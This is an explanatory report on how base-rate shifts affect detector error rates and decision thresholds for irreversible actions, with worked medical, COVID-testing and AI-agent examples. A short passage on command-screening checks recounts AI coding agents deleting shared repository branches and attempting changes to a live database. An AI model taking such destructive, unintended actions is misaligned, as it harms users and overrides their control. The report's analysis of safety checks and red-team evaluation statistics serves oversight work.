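# Setting decision thresholds for irreversible actions when base rates shift during operation

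## Error rates, base rates and irreversible actions

A decision threshold is the score above which a system treats a case as positive and acts on it. For example, a clinic orders a biopsy, a bank holds a payment, an air-defence crew fires, or a software check stops a command from an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run code and send messages). Designers usually choose the threshold by testing the system on a sample of cases with known status. Positives may be far rarer or far more common among the cases the system later handles than they were in that sample. Its error rates can stay the same as in testing while the share of its actions that are mistaken rises tenfold. If nobody can undo those actions, correcting the threshold later does not help the cases already decided.

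Here, a "positive" is a case of the kind the system looks for, such as a sick patient, a sanctioned party, a hostile aircraft or a harmful command.

### Error rates and predictive value

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman et al., 2021) explains the basic measures using records of 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy after a raised blood test result. Each man's score is the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in his blood divided by the volume of his prostate. The threshold is 0.08, and the biopsy provides the true diagnosis.

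| | Significant cancer | No significant cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.08 or above (flagged) | 489 | 1,400 | 1,889 |
| Score below 0.08 (not flagged) | 10 | 263 | 273 |
| Total | 499 | 1,663 | 2,162 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system flags, here 489 of 499, or 98%. The remaining 2% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system flags, here 1,400 of 1,663, or 84%. Medical papers more often give its complement, specificity, which is 16%. The base rate, called "prevalence" in medicine, is the share of all cases that are positive, here 499 of 2,162, or 23%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 489 of 1,889, or 26%. So a flag at this threshold raises a man's probability of cancer only from 23% to 26%, despite the 98% sensitivity.

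Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Going from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the false positive rate from 97% to 43% and the sensitivity from 99.6% to 72%. Which threshold is better depends on the base rate and on how much harm each type of error does.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each use a single column of the table, so neither has to change if the number of men with cancer doubles. Predictive value uses a row, which combines both columns, so it changes whenever their relative size does. A person deciding whether to act knows only the row (the test result), not the column (whether the man has cancer).

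### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is for a positive than for a negative. For a flag, that is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Written in odds, as Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, sets it out, Bayes' rule takes one multiplication:

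$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Without other information about the case, the prior odds come from the base rate.

A flag from a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 95. For every 100,000 cases, the detector produces the following results:

| Base rate | True positives flagged | False positives | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Positive predictive value |
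|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 1 to 9 | 10.6 to 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 1 to 99 | 0.96 to 1 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 1 to 999 | 0.095 to 1 | 9% |

As the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, true positives fall a hundredfold, but false positives hardly change because nearly all cases are negative in every row. The share of actions that are mistakes therefore rises from about one in twelve to more than nine in ten. An auditor who re-measured the detector's error rates would find nothing wrong with it, and an operator could easily take the drop in total flags from 10,400 to 1,094 for good news.

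The prior can differ sharply between two people who take the same test. Habibzadeh considers an 80-year-old man and a 25-year-old man who both test positive on a PSA test with 72% sensitivity and 93% specificity. With assumed prior probabilities of 80% and 0.5%, the older man has a 97% probability of prostate cancer and the younger man has a probability of less than 5%.

Many systems report a probability instead of just a flag, and that probability also depends on the base rate. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that half of the cases it scores at 50% are positive. If a system is calibrated at a base rate of 10%, a score of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If the base rate then falls to 1%, the same evidence yields a true probability of about 8%, so an operator who still acts at a score of 50% is using an outdated threshold.

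### Three changes that look alike

This arithmetic assumes that only the proportions of positives and negatives change, while each class looks the same as before. This is called prevalence shift, or label shift in machine-learning papers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. A fraud filter can cause the shift by working well enough that fraudsters give up. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that developers can cause it too, because balancing the classes in the training data, a routine step, gives the model a base rate that no hospital has.

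The appearance of the cases may also change. Castro and colleagues distinguish manifestation shift, where a disease shows up differently in the body, from acquisition shift, where a new scanner or imaging protocol records the same body differently. Either can alter the sensitivity and the false positive rate, and then the rates measured in testing no longer apply.

The meaning of a label can also change. Two hospitals may grade the same image by different scales, or trainees may replace senior radiologists as annotators. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. It is easy to confuse with "label shift" because of that term's name, but label shift is a change in how many cases have a label, not in the criteria for assigning it.

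A drop in the base rate can be hard for an operator to tell apart from a rise in the false positive rate. In the worked example, predictive value falls from 91% to 49% when the base rate drops from 10% to 1%. It falls to the same 49% if the base rate stays at 10% but a change in the appearance of negatives raises the false positive rate from 1% to 11%. An operator can distinguish them by the number of flags per 100,000 cases, which falls from 10,400 to 1,940 in the first case and rises to 19,400 in the second. In practice, though, the two changes often occur together, and someone has to be tracking the number of flags. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

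The right correction depends on what has changed. If only the base rate has changed and the new one is known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for manifestation shift or annotation shift without strong assumptions about how the change works. If definitions have changed, people may have to relabel part of the data.

### A tested error rate is an estimate

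So far we have treated the 1% false positive rate as known. In practice it is estimated from a finite test, which may contain no examples of a rare error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates the rule of three for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule is that if an event has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* exceeds 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This limit is the true rate *p* at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in *n* patients. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ with logarithms gives $p \approx 3/n$ for small *p*.

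Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and produced no false positives on 300 negative test cases. Its false positive rate could be anything up to about 1%. At a base rate of 10% this uncertainty is tolerable, because the predictive value is between 91% and 100%. At 0.1% the predictive value is between 9% and 100%, which gives the operator almost no basis for deciding whether to act. By the rule of three, supporting a predictive value of at least 90% requires about 260 negative test cases with no false positives at a 10% base rate, 2,800 at 1% and 28,400 at 0.1%. If the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1% during operation, a test that was large enough before can be about a hundred times too small.

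The same problem is worse for miss rates, because positives are often scarce in the test data too. If a test includes sixty positives and none are missed, the true miss rate could still be 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, testers need 299 prompts without a harmful answer. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. After 520 clean prompts, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 0.1% versus 0.05% is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should barely change their mind. The calculation also assumes that trials are roughly independent. Kaur separately requires the test inputs to represent those the model will receive in use, and no number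 of prompts can compensate for an unrepresentative test.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Here, an irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a loss comparable to the harm. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the traveller can cancel for a fee. An action is irreversible when compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels, adding "hard to recover" for actions such as changing credentials, where recovery needs another person or an unbounded effort.

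The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. The second view is safer for setting thresholds, because a correction may fix a wrong meeting time but cannot undo the leak of a medical record.

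Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Even with a full record, an action that is easy to reverse at first may become harder to reverse later. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy after an agent's mistake recovered the original contents perfectly, but in all eight trials where someone had since edited the file, it also erased that person's work.

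The share of irreversible actions depends on whether one counts the tools available to agents or the calls agents make. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry labels 115 of 536 agent tools (about 21%) irreversible, but when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and most of the others were higher. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, assigned those labels, and the base-rate arithmetic applies to them too. If Claude wrongly marked 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be false positives. Any irreversible calls it missed would make the true share higher.

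### Which error is final

When a system acts on positives, the irreversible error is usually the false positive. A surgeon who removes healthy tissue cannot restore it, and a missile crew that fires on a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003, cannot recall the missile. Holding fire or ordering another scan keeps the choice open, which is valuable in itself. For these systems, a fall in the base rate is the dangerous change, because a larger share of their actions are then false positives. But a missed bomber can drop its bombs and a missed tumour can spread, so in combat and medicine both errors may be irreversible.

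By contrast, when a check screens an agent's commands, a miss is harder to undo than a false alarm. A person can approve a harmless command a minute after the check stops it, but a harmful command that the check misses will run. Anthropic built such a check into its coding agent, Claude Code, to catch dangerous actions that the user did not intend. In earlier incidents that the company logged, one agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another attempted structural changes to a live database. Sanctions screening is similar, since a bank can release a payment it held by mistake much more easily than it can recover one it sent.

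For these checks, the dangerous change is a rise in the base rate. The detector from the worked example misses 5% of harmful commands at both base rates considered here, so 5 harmful commands get through per 100,000 commands when 0.1% are harmful, and 500 get through when 10% are.

The same event can be a false positive for one system and a miss for another. If an agent classes an honest customer's account as fraudulent and deletes it, the agent has produced a false positive, and the check that allowed the deletion has missed a harmful command.

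## Whether a test's error rates stay fixed when prevalence changes: medical screening

The worked examples so far changed the base rate but held the detector's error rates fixed. Medical students learn to make the same assumption, treating sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test and predictive value as dependent on the population. Monaghan and colleagues tell their readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable". They add in brackets that study design and population can make both vary with prevalence, but set this aside as too advanced.

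It follows from the two-by-two table that a test's error rates stay fixed when prevalence changes, as long as any new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a scan finds 90 of the 100 tumours among a hospital's patients. If the number of tumours doubles because the hospital takes over a neighbouring district, the scan should find about 180 of 200. If it doubles because the hospital starts inviting people without symptoms, many of the extra tumours will be small. The scan might find only 60 of the extra 100, which would lower its sensitivity from 90% to 75% even though the scanner is unchanged.

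### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a simple model. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more for diabetes. Each person has a true value, which the test measures with some error. A person whose true value is 12 will almost never get a result below 7, but a person at 7.2 often will. The chance of a wrong result therefore depends on how close the person is to the cut-off, and sensitivity is an average over the people with the disease who happen to be tested.

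When the population's average glucose falls, fewer people are above the cut-off, and most of them are only just above it, so the test misses a larger share of them. Most people below the cut-off are now far below it, so the false positive rate falls. Across the range of prevalence that Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

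Other diseases can also cause false positives. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, rises in kidney failure and pulmonary hypertension too. Doctors are more likely to order the test for people with such conditions than for healthy people, so people without heart failure are harder to classify in a clinic than in the general public.

Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, and wrongly flags 15% of people with a similar disease and 1% of healthy people. Suppose also that these four rates are the same everywhere.

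| | Specialist clinic | Population screening |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 1% |
| Severe cases among positives | 80% | 20% |
| Similar diseases among negatives | 50% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 1.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 11 | 46 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 32% |

The textbook method keeps the clinic's error rates and changes only the base rate. In this case, it gives a positive predictive value of 10% in screening, when the true figure is 32%. It also gives a miss rate of 14%, when the test actually misses 41% of cases.

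Other study designs make a test's sensitivity and specificity both look better. In a case-control study, researchers collect known positives from one place and known negatives from another, which usually leaves out the borderline cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor reading two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. At a base rate of 10%, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report and 50% according to the second, a difference that could well change whether the doctor prescribes antibiotics.

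Knowing the base rate is not enough to predict a test's error rates. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations, each with 20% of people having the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when most people's values lay near the cut-off, compared with 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

### The size of the effect in published studies

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses in 92 Cochrane reviews. They excluded case-control studies, in which researchers set the prevalence. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into quarters by prevalence. Compared with the lowest quarter, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.17, 1.32 and 1.47 times as high in the second, third and highest quarters.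 The odds that it correctly cleared a person without the disease were 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 times as high.

For example, if a test has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the lowest quarter, these odds ratios imply about 85% and 90% in the highest. Its false positive rate doubles from 5% to about 10%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 16 to about 8.5.

An earlier analysis that pooled 23 meta-analyses also found that specificity fell as prevalence rose. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that about one in three of those meta-analyses showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and an error rate, and that the drop in specificity was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point of prevalence. Some of the changes reached 40 points. The pooled analysis found no consistent pattern for sensitivity, which Murad and colleagues attribute to its smaller size.

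Neither analysis shows that prevalence itself changes the error rates. A lower threshold also raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and Murad and colleagues could not adjust for differences in threshold between studies. If radiologists in a busy cancer clinic call doubtful scans positive more readily, the same pattern appears without any difference in the patients. An imperfect reference test can also distort both rates by an amount that depends on prevalence. Whatever the cause, a large difference in base rate is a warning to operators that the error rates may differ too. Yet only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed the spectrum effect, and only 7 analysed their studies by prevalence.

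### COVID-19 antigen tests

Rapid antigen tests detect proteins of the COVID-19 virus in a swab within minutes. US regulators first authorised them for people with symptoms, and universities, employers and nursing homes then used them to screen people without symptoms. On 3 November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent laboratories a letter warning about false positives, as *COVID antigen tests carry false positive risk* (Oakes, 2020) reported the next day.

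*FDA Warns of False Positives for COVID-19 Antigen Tests*, a reprint of the FDA's letter in the laboratory magazine CLP, includes the agency's calculation that a test with 98% specificity has a positive predictive value of just over 80% at a prevalence of 10%, about 30% at 1% and only 4% at 0.1%. The FDA had received reports of false positives from nursing homes and advised staff to consider confirming positive results within 48 hours by PCR, a slower and more accurate laboratory test.

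The FDA did not state a sensitivity, but its figures fit a sensitivity of about 80% at all three levels of prevalence, so it was applying the textbook assumption that sensitivity stays fixed when prevalence changes. Pray, Ford and colleagues (2021) collected data that could test this assumption in *Performance of an Antigen-Based Test for Asymptomatic and Symptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Testing*. They took 1,098 pairs of swabs at two Wisconsin universities in September and October 2020, and ran an antigen test on one swab of each pair and PCR on the other.

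| | With symptoms | Without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of swabs | 227 | 871 |
| Base rate (by PCR) | 17.6% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (32 of 40) | 41% (7 of 17) |
| False positive rate | 1.1% (2 of 187) | 1.6% (14 of 854) |
| Positive predictive value | 94% (32 of 34) | 33% (7 of 21) |

If the error rates found in people with symptoms had stayed the same, the lower base rate alone would have cut the positive predictive value from 94% to about 60%. Changes in the error rates account for the rest of the drop, from about 60% to 33%.

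The counts are small, though, and eight of the 14 false positives among people without symptoms came from a single hour at one site. Investigators found no user error. Without those eight, the predictive value would have been 54%. A Canadian workplace programme had a similar problem on a larger scale. Contagion's *High False Positive Rate with Rapid Antigen Test for SARS-CoV-2* links the programme's 462 false positives, out of 1,103 checked results, to one manufacturer's batch. A faulty batch or a brief problem at one site can raise the false positive rate at any prevalence, and at low prevalence it can account for most of the positive results.

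The drop in sensitivity is easier to explain, because the infected swabs that the antigen test missed contained much less viral RNA than those it caught. Pray and colleagues could not grow live virus from any of the missed swabs from people without symptoms. The test may therefore be better at finding infectious people than its 41% sensitivity suggests, although a person can be infectious even if the culture fails.

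If viral load determines sensitivity, sensitivity should be similar in groups with similar viral loads. *High Sensitivity and NPV for BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen Test in Children* reports that children with and without symptoms at a mass testing site had similar viral loads, and the test's sensitivity was 92.3% in one group and 92.6% in the other.

Most screening programmes had results closer to Wisconsin's. Cochrane's *How accurate are rapid antigen tests for diagnosing COVID-19?*, a review of 146 groups of people without symptoms, reports an average sensitivity of 55.0% and specificity of 99.5%. In three of the four kinds of screening programme it covers, sensitivity was about 41%.

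Specificity appears to vary much less than sensitivity, but at low prevalence small differences in it have large effects. *Rapid, Point-of-Care Antigen Tests for Diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Dinnes, Sharma and Berhane, 2022), an earlier edition of the review, found 99.1% specificity in people with symptoms and 99.7% in people without, so false positives were three times as common among uninfected people with symptoms. In the newer edition, the tests caught 59% of infections among people who had probably met an infected person and 53% among people with no known contact. At a prevalence of 0.5%, however, a positive result was less reliable in the first group, with a predictive value of 33% against 40%, because specificity was 99.4% instead of 99.6%.

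When few of the people tested have the condition, a small difference in specificity can greatly change the share of positives that are correct. *Multicenter Postimplementation Assessment of the Positive Predictive Value* covers 71,847 tests of staff without symptoms in Alberta's care homes. Only 39 of the 87 positives were correct, and the positive predictive value was 23% for one brand of test and 70% for the other. Since nearly everyone tested was healthy, the false positive rates were roughly 0.2% and 0.02%. Few buyers would see a difference between the corresponding specificities, 99.8% and 99.98%, in a validation report. By the rule of three, even ruling out a false positive rate above 0.2% requires testing about 1,500 healthy people without a false positive.

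Screening at low prevalence can work well on the first test if the false positive rate is low enough. *Role of Rapid Antigen Testing in Population-Based SARS-CoV-2 Screening* reports that in a mass screening at 1.3% prevalence, specificity was 99.97% and about 95% of positives were true positives.

A second test can help when the first is less specific, but its error rates need to be measured separately. *Comparative Effectiveness of Single vs Repeated Rapid SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Testing* reports 623 positives in 179,127 tests from a workplace programme, 62% of them false. When a repeat antigen test was also positive, PCR confirmed 92%. The repeat test wrongly flagged 17 of the 345 uninfected people who took it (5%), whereas the first test had wrongly flagged about 0.2% of uninfected people. Uninfected people who have already tested positive differ from typical uninfected people, so multiplying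 the two original false positive rates would have made a double positive look far more certain than it was.

### RARE25: judging detectors at the prevalence of real surveillance

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that is, or may become, cancer) while it can still be treated through the endoscope. Fewer than 1% of these patients develop cancer in a year, so nearly all the images show nothing of concern. Developers usually test detection software on image sets enriched with extra positives.

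In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on RARE25, a public competition they organised to measure weaknesses that don't show up in test sets enriched with disease cases. Teams received 3,095 training images from two Dutch hospitals, 158 of them with neoplasia. The organisers held back a test set of 26,408 images from a network of 12 centres, and 12% of these images showed neoplasia. Because 12% was still too high, they also drew 1,000 samples from the test set, each with all the normal images and only enough neoplasia images to give a ratio of 100 normal images to 1 with neoplasia. The main measure was the positive predictive value at the threshold where a system detects 90% of neoplasia.

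Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final system. The best, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a positive predictive value of 32% on the full test set and 3.5% at a ratio of 100 normal images to 1 abnormal image, where no team reached 4%. At that ratio, it flagged about 28 normal images for every image it flagged correctly.

Both results come from the same system and the same pool of images, so the base rate explains the fall. The 32% figure implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, and Bayes' rule then predicts 3.3% at 100 to 1, close to the measured value. The system's AUROC on the full set was 0.92. AUROC is the probability that the system scores a random positive above a random negative, and it does not depend on the base rate. A buyer who saw only the AUROC could easily expect the alarm to be useful.

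The teams' results on their own data fell for a second reason. A team from Ajou University and the Korean institute ETRI had measured a predictive value of 25% by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest. About 5% of those images showed neoplasia. Moving to 100 to 1 would by itself have brought 25% down to about 6%, and the final result was below 4%, so the error rates had probably worsened as well. A University of Tokyo team saw its AUROC drop from 0.95 in cross-validation to 0.77 on a separate development set, and blamed differences in imaging conditions and between centres. (Its final entry still came second.)

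RARE25 shows the effect of enrichment that changes only the number of positives, which an evaluator can correct for with Bayes' rule, but that correction doesn't work if enrichment also changes the kind of positives. The 3.5% figure depends on lesions in everyday surveillance being as visible as those in the test set, for which reviewers had confirmed visible lesions in the older images. Every team's system caught the advanced lesions that the organisers show as examples, but most missed the subtlest ones. If everyday surveillance has a higher proportion of subtle lesions, a threshold set for 90% sensitivity will catch fewer than 90% of lesions.

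### Which part of an error rate carries over

A sensitivity measured in validation is an average over groups of positives:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_g (\text{share of positives in group } g) \times (\text{detection rate in group } g)$$

The false positive rate is the same kind of average, taken over groups of negatives. In the invented example, the detection rates of 95% for severe cases and 50% for mild ones stayed the same from clinic to screening, but the overall rate of 86% did not, because the shares of severe and mild cases had changed. An overall error rate carries over if the mix within each class stays the same, or if the test does equally well on every group. Usher-Smith and colleagues set a condition that is stricter than necessary, since it also requires the disease to be either fully present or absent, and they say it is rarely met.

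The rates within groups carry over only if the test works as before, with no bad batch or unfamiliar scanner, and people still define a positive the same way. These conditions are hard to check from routine data. In *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a student thesis on X-ray grading, Ianatchkova (2026) points out that a different scanner and a different grading habit can each change which label goes with which image, and the patient's true condition is usually not on record to show which of the two changed.

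If a test's developer reports error rates separately for mild cases, severe cases, healthy people and people with similar diseases, a later user can recompute the average rates for a new mix of people. A user who has only one pair of overall rates from a specialist clinic has to guess what they would be. Murad and colleagues recommend planning this kind of separate analysis wherever severity or prevalence varies widely.

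The false positive rate is much easier to re-measure in a new population than the miss rate. When infection is rare, nearly everyone tested is uninfected, so the share of tests that come back positive is a ceiling on the false positive rate. In Alberta that ceiling was 0.12% before anyone ran a confirmatory test. Measuring the miss rate requires finding infected people among those who tested negative. In Cochrane's example of 10,000 people with no known contact, 24 of the 9,934 people with negative antigen results are infected, so it would take about 400 PCR tests of that group, on average, to find one missed infection.

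## How the best threshold depends on the base rate and on costs

Even if a detector's error rates fit the people it now tests, how much evidence its operator should require before acting depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. To isolate these effects, we assume that positives and negatives each look as they did in testing.

### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case is positive, given all the evidence about it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on a negative and $C_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act on a positive, with correct decisions counted as zero. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

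$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

In medicine, the rule goes back to work by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the 1970s. They later added a third choice, ordering another test first. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews and simplifies their original work. In machine learning, the usual reference is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

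Each cost is the difference between two outcomes for the same case. $C_{FN}$ is how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it, so it is small even for a deadly disease if no treatment works.

Doctors' thresholds vary widely for this reason. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for choosing more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

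The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns a 2% fee when it approves an honest one. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a $20 benefit because it catches a fraudster. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it exceeds 2.3%.

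The odds form of Bayes' rule turns the probability threshold into a threshold on the evidence. Acting is cheaper when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1 - \text{base rate}}{\text{base rate}} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces this formula to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals. The base rate appears in the formula but not in the probability threshold, because *p* already takes it into account.

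A change in the base rate can move the best threshold a long way. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, apply the formula to a weak tuberculosis test, using a 1971 estimate that a miss costs 400 times as much as a false positive. At the US prevalence they use, 0.05%, the best threshold flags about 2% of healthy people and 14% of sick people. At the 0.87% prevalence of Lusaka province in Zambia, it flags 78% of healthy people and 96% of sick people. They keep the American cost ratio for Zambia to isolate the effect of prevalence, so the figures are not a recommendation for either country.

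### A detector with two bell curves

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the positives' density at *x* divided by the negatives', which simplifies to $e^{3x - 4.5}$. Suppose also that a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, as it might be when the action is irreversible.

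At a base rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio must exceed 9 × 10 = 90, so the best threshold is

$$x = \frac{\ln 90 + 4.5}{3} = 3.0$$

At 1%, the likelihood ratio must exceed 99 × 10 = 990, and the best threshold is 3.8.

The threshold of 3.0 works well at the 10% base rate. Among 10,000 cases, the detector finds 500 of the 1,000 positives and flags about 12 negatives. If each miss counts as 1, the total cost is 622, compared with 1,000 for never acting. The next table shows the results when the base rate falls to 1%.

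| Policy at a 1% base rate | Threshold | Sensitivity | Misses | False positives | Cost per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale threshold | 3.0 | 50% | 50 | 13.4 | 184 |
| Corrected threshold | 3.8 | 21% | 79 | 0.7 | 86 |
| Never acting | none | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The operator would do better to switch the detector off than to keep the outdated threshold. The number of correct actions for each mistaken one has fallen from about 41 to fewer than four, and ten are needed to break even.

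The corrected threshold more than halves the cost, but sensitivity falls from 50% to 21%. Someone who watches only sensitivity will think the correction made the detector worse. The stale threshold finds 29 more positives, but it also adds almost 13 false positives, which cost as much as 126 misses.

### Correcting only once

The probability threshold in this example is 91% at both base rates, but the score that corresponds to it changes. A case with a score of 3.0 has a 91% probability of being positive when the base rate is 10%, and a 48% probability when it is 1%.

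The same thing happens in the other direction when the base rate rises. In an example from Chris Stucchio's blog post about label shift, untreated patients with a disease die, while the treatment kills 5% of healthy people who receive it. The rule gives a probability threshold of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8% (Stucchio's figure of 5.26% is a division error). If an outbreak raises the base rate from 1% to 10%, a patient whose score used to correspond to a 4.8% chance of being ill now has about a 35% chance. A clinic that keeps its old cut-off on the raw score will turn away many people it should treat.

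An operator can correct for the shift by recalibrating the probabilities to the new base rate and keeping the probability threshold, or by keeping the scores and moving the score threshold. Elkan proves the recalibration formula, which in odds form multiplies the old odds by the new prior odds and divides by the old prior odds. The two corrections lead to the same decisions. More generally, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that picking the best threshold for a poorly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

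Recalibrating the model and also raising the threshold counts the shift twice. This could easily happen if one team updates the model while another, seeing too many false alarms, makes the alarm stricter. In the example, the fall from 10% to 1% divides the prior odds by 11. If the first team recalibrates and the second raises the required odds from 10 to 110, the alarm sounds only when the probability reaches 99.1%, which corresponds to a score of 4.6. Sensitivity falls to 5.5%, and the cost per 10,000 cases is 95, hardly better than never acting. Recording the base rate used for the current scores would prevent the mistake.

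### Other rules for setting a threshold

Many organisations choose a threshold without stating costs or a base rate. They may fix the false positive rate, the predictive value or the sensitivity, or guard against the worst case. The next table applies such rules to the same detector. The false positive rate and the predictive value are fixed at the levels that the best threshold gives at a 10% base rate.

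| Rule | Threshold at 10% | Cost at 10% | Threshold at 1% | Cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 3.0 | 622 | 3.8 | 86 |
| False positive rate of 0.13% | 3.0 | 622 | 3.0 | 184 |
| Positive predictive value of 97.6% | 3.0 | 622 | 3.9 | 87 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 1.7 | 3,958 | 1.7 | 4,254 |
| Minimax over all base rates | 2.1 | 1,820 | 2.1 | 1,820 |
| Never acting | none | 1,000 | none | 100 |

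The approach of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson is to fix the false positive rate and then maximize sensitivity. The threshold doesn't change with the base rate, so at a base rate of 1% this rule keeps the stale threshold. Swets and colleagues accept the rule where people can say that a certain false positive rate is tolerable and anything higher is not. The rule also limits the number of negatives harmed per 10,000 cases at any base rate, and the operator needs only negative cases to set the threshold. However, it does not ensure that there are enough correct actions to justify those harms.

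A fixed positive predictive value adapts much better. At a base rate of 1%, it leads to only slightly greater losses than the best threshold. It makes sense when an organisation has to justify its actions to the people affected and can find out afterwards which actions were right. The target should be higher than 91%, the probability at which acting breaks even, because predictive value is an average over all flagged cases. If that average is 91%, there are ten true positives for each false positive, the gains and losses cancel, and the detector is worth no more than never acting. The 91% should apply to the least certain case on which the system acts, which puts the average higher.

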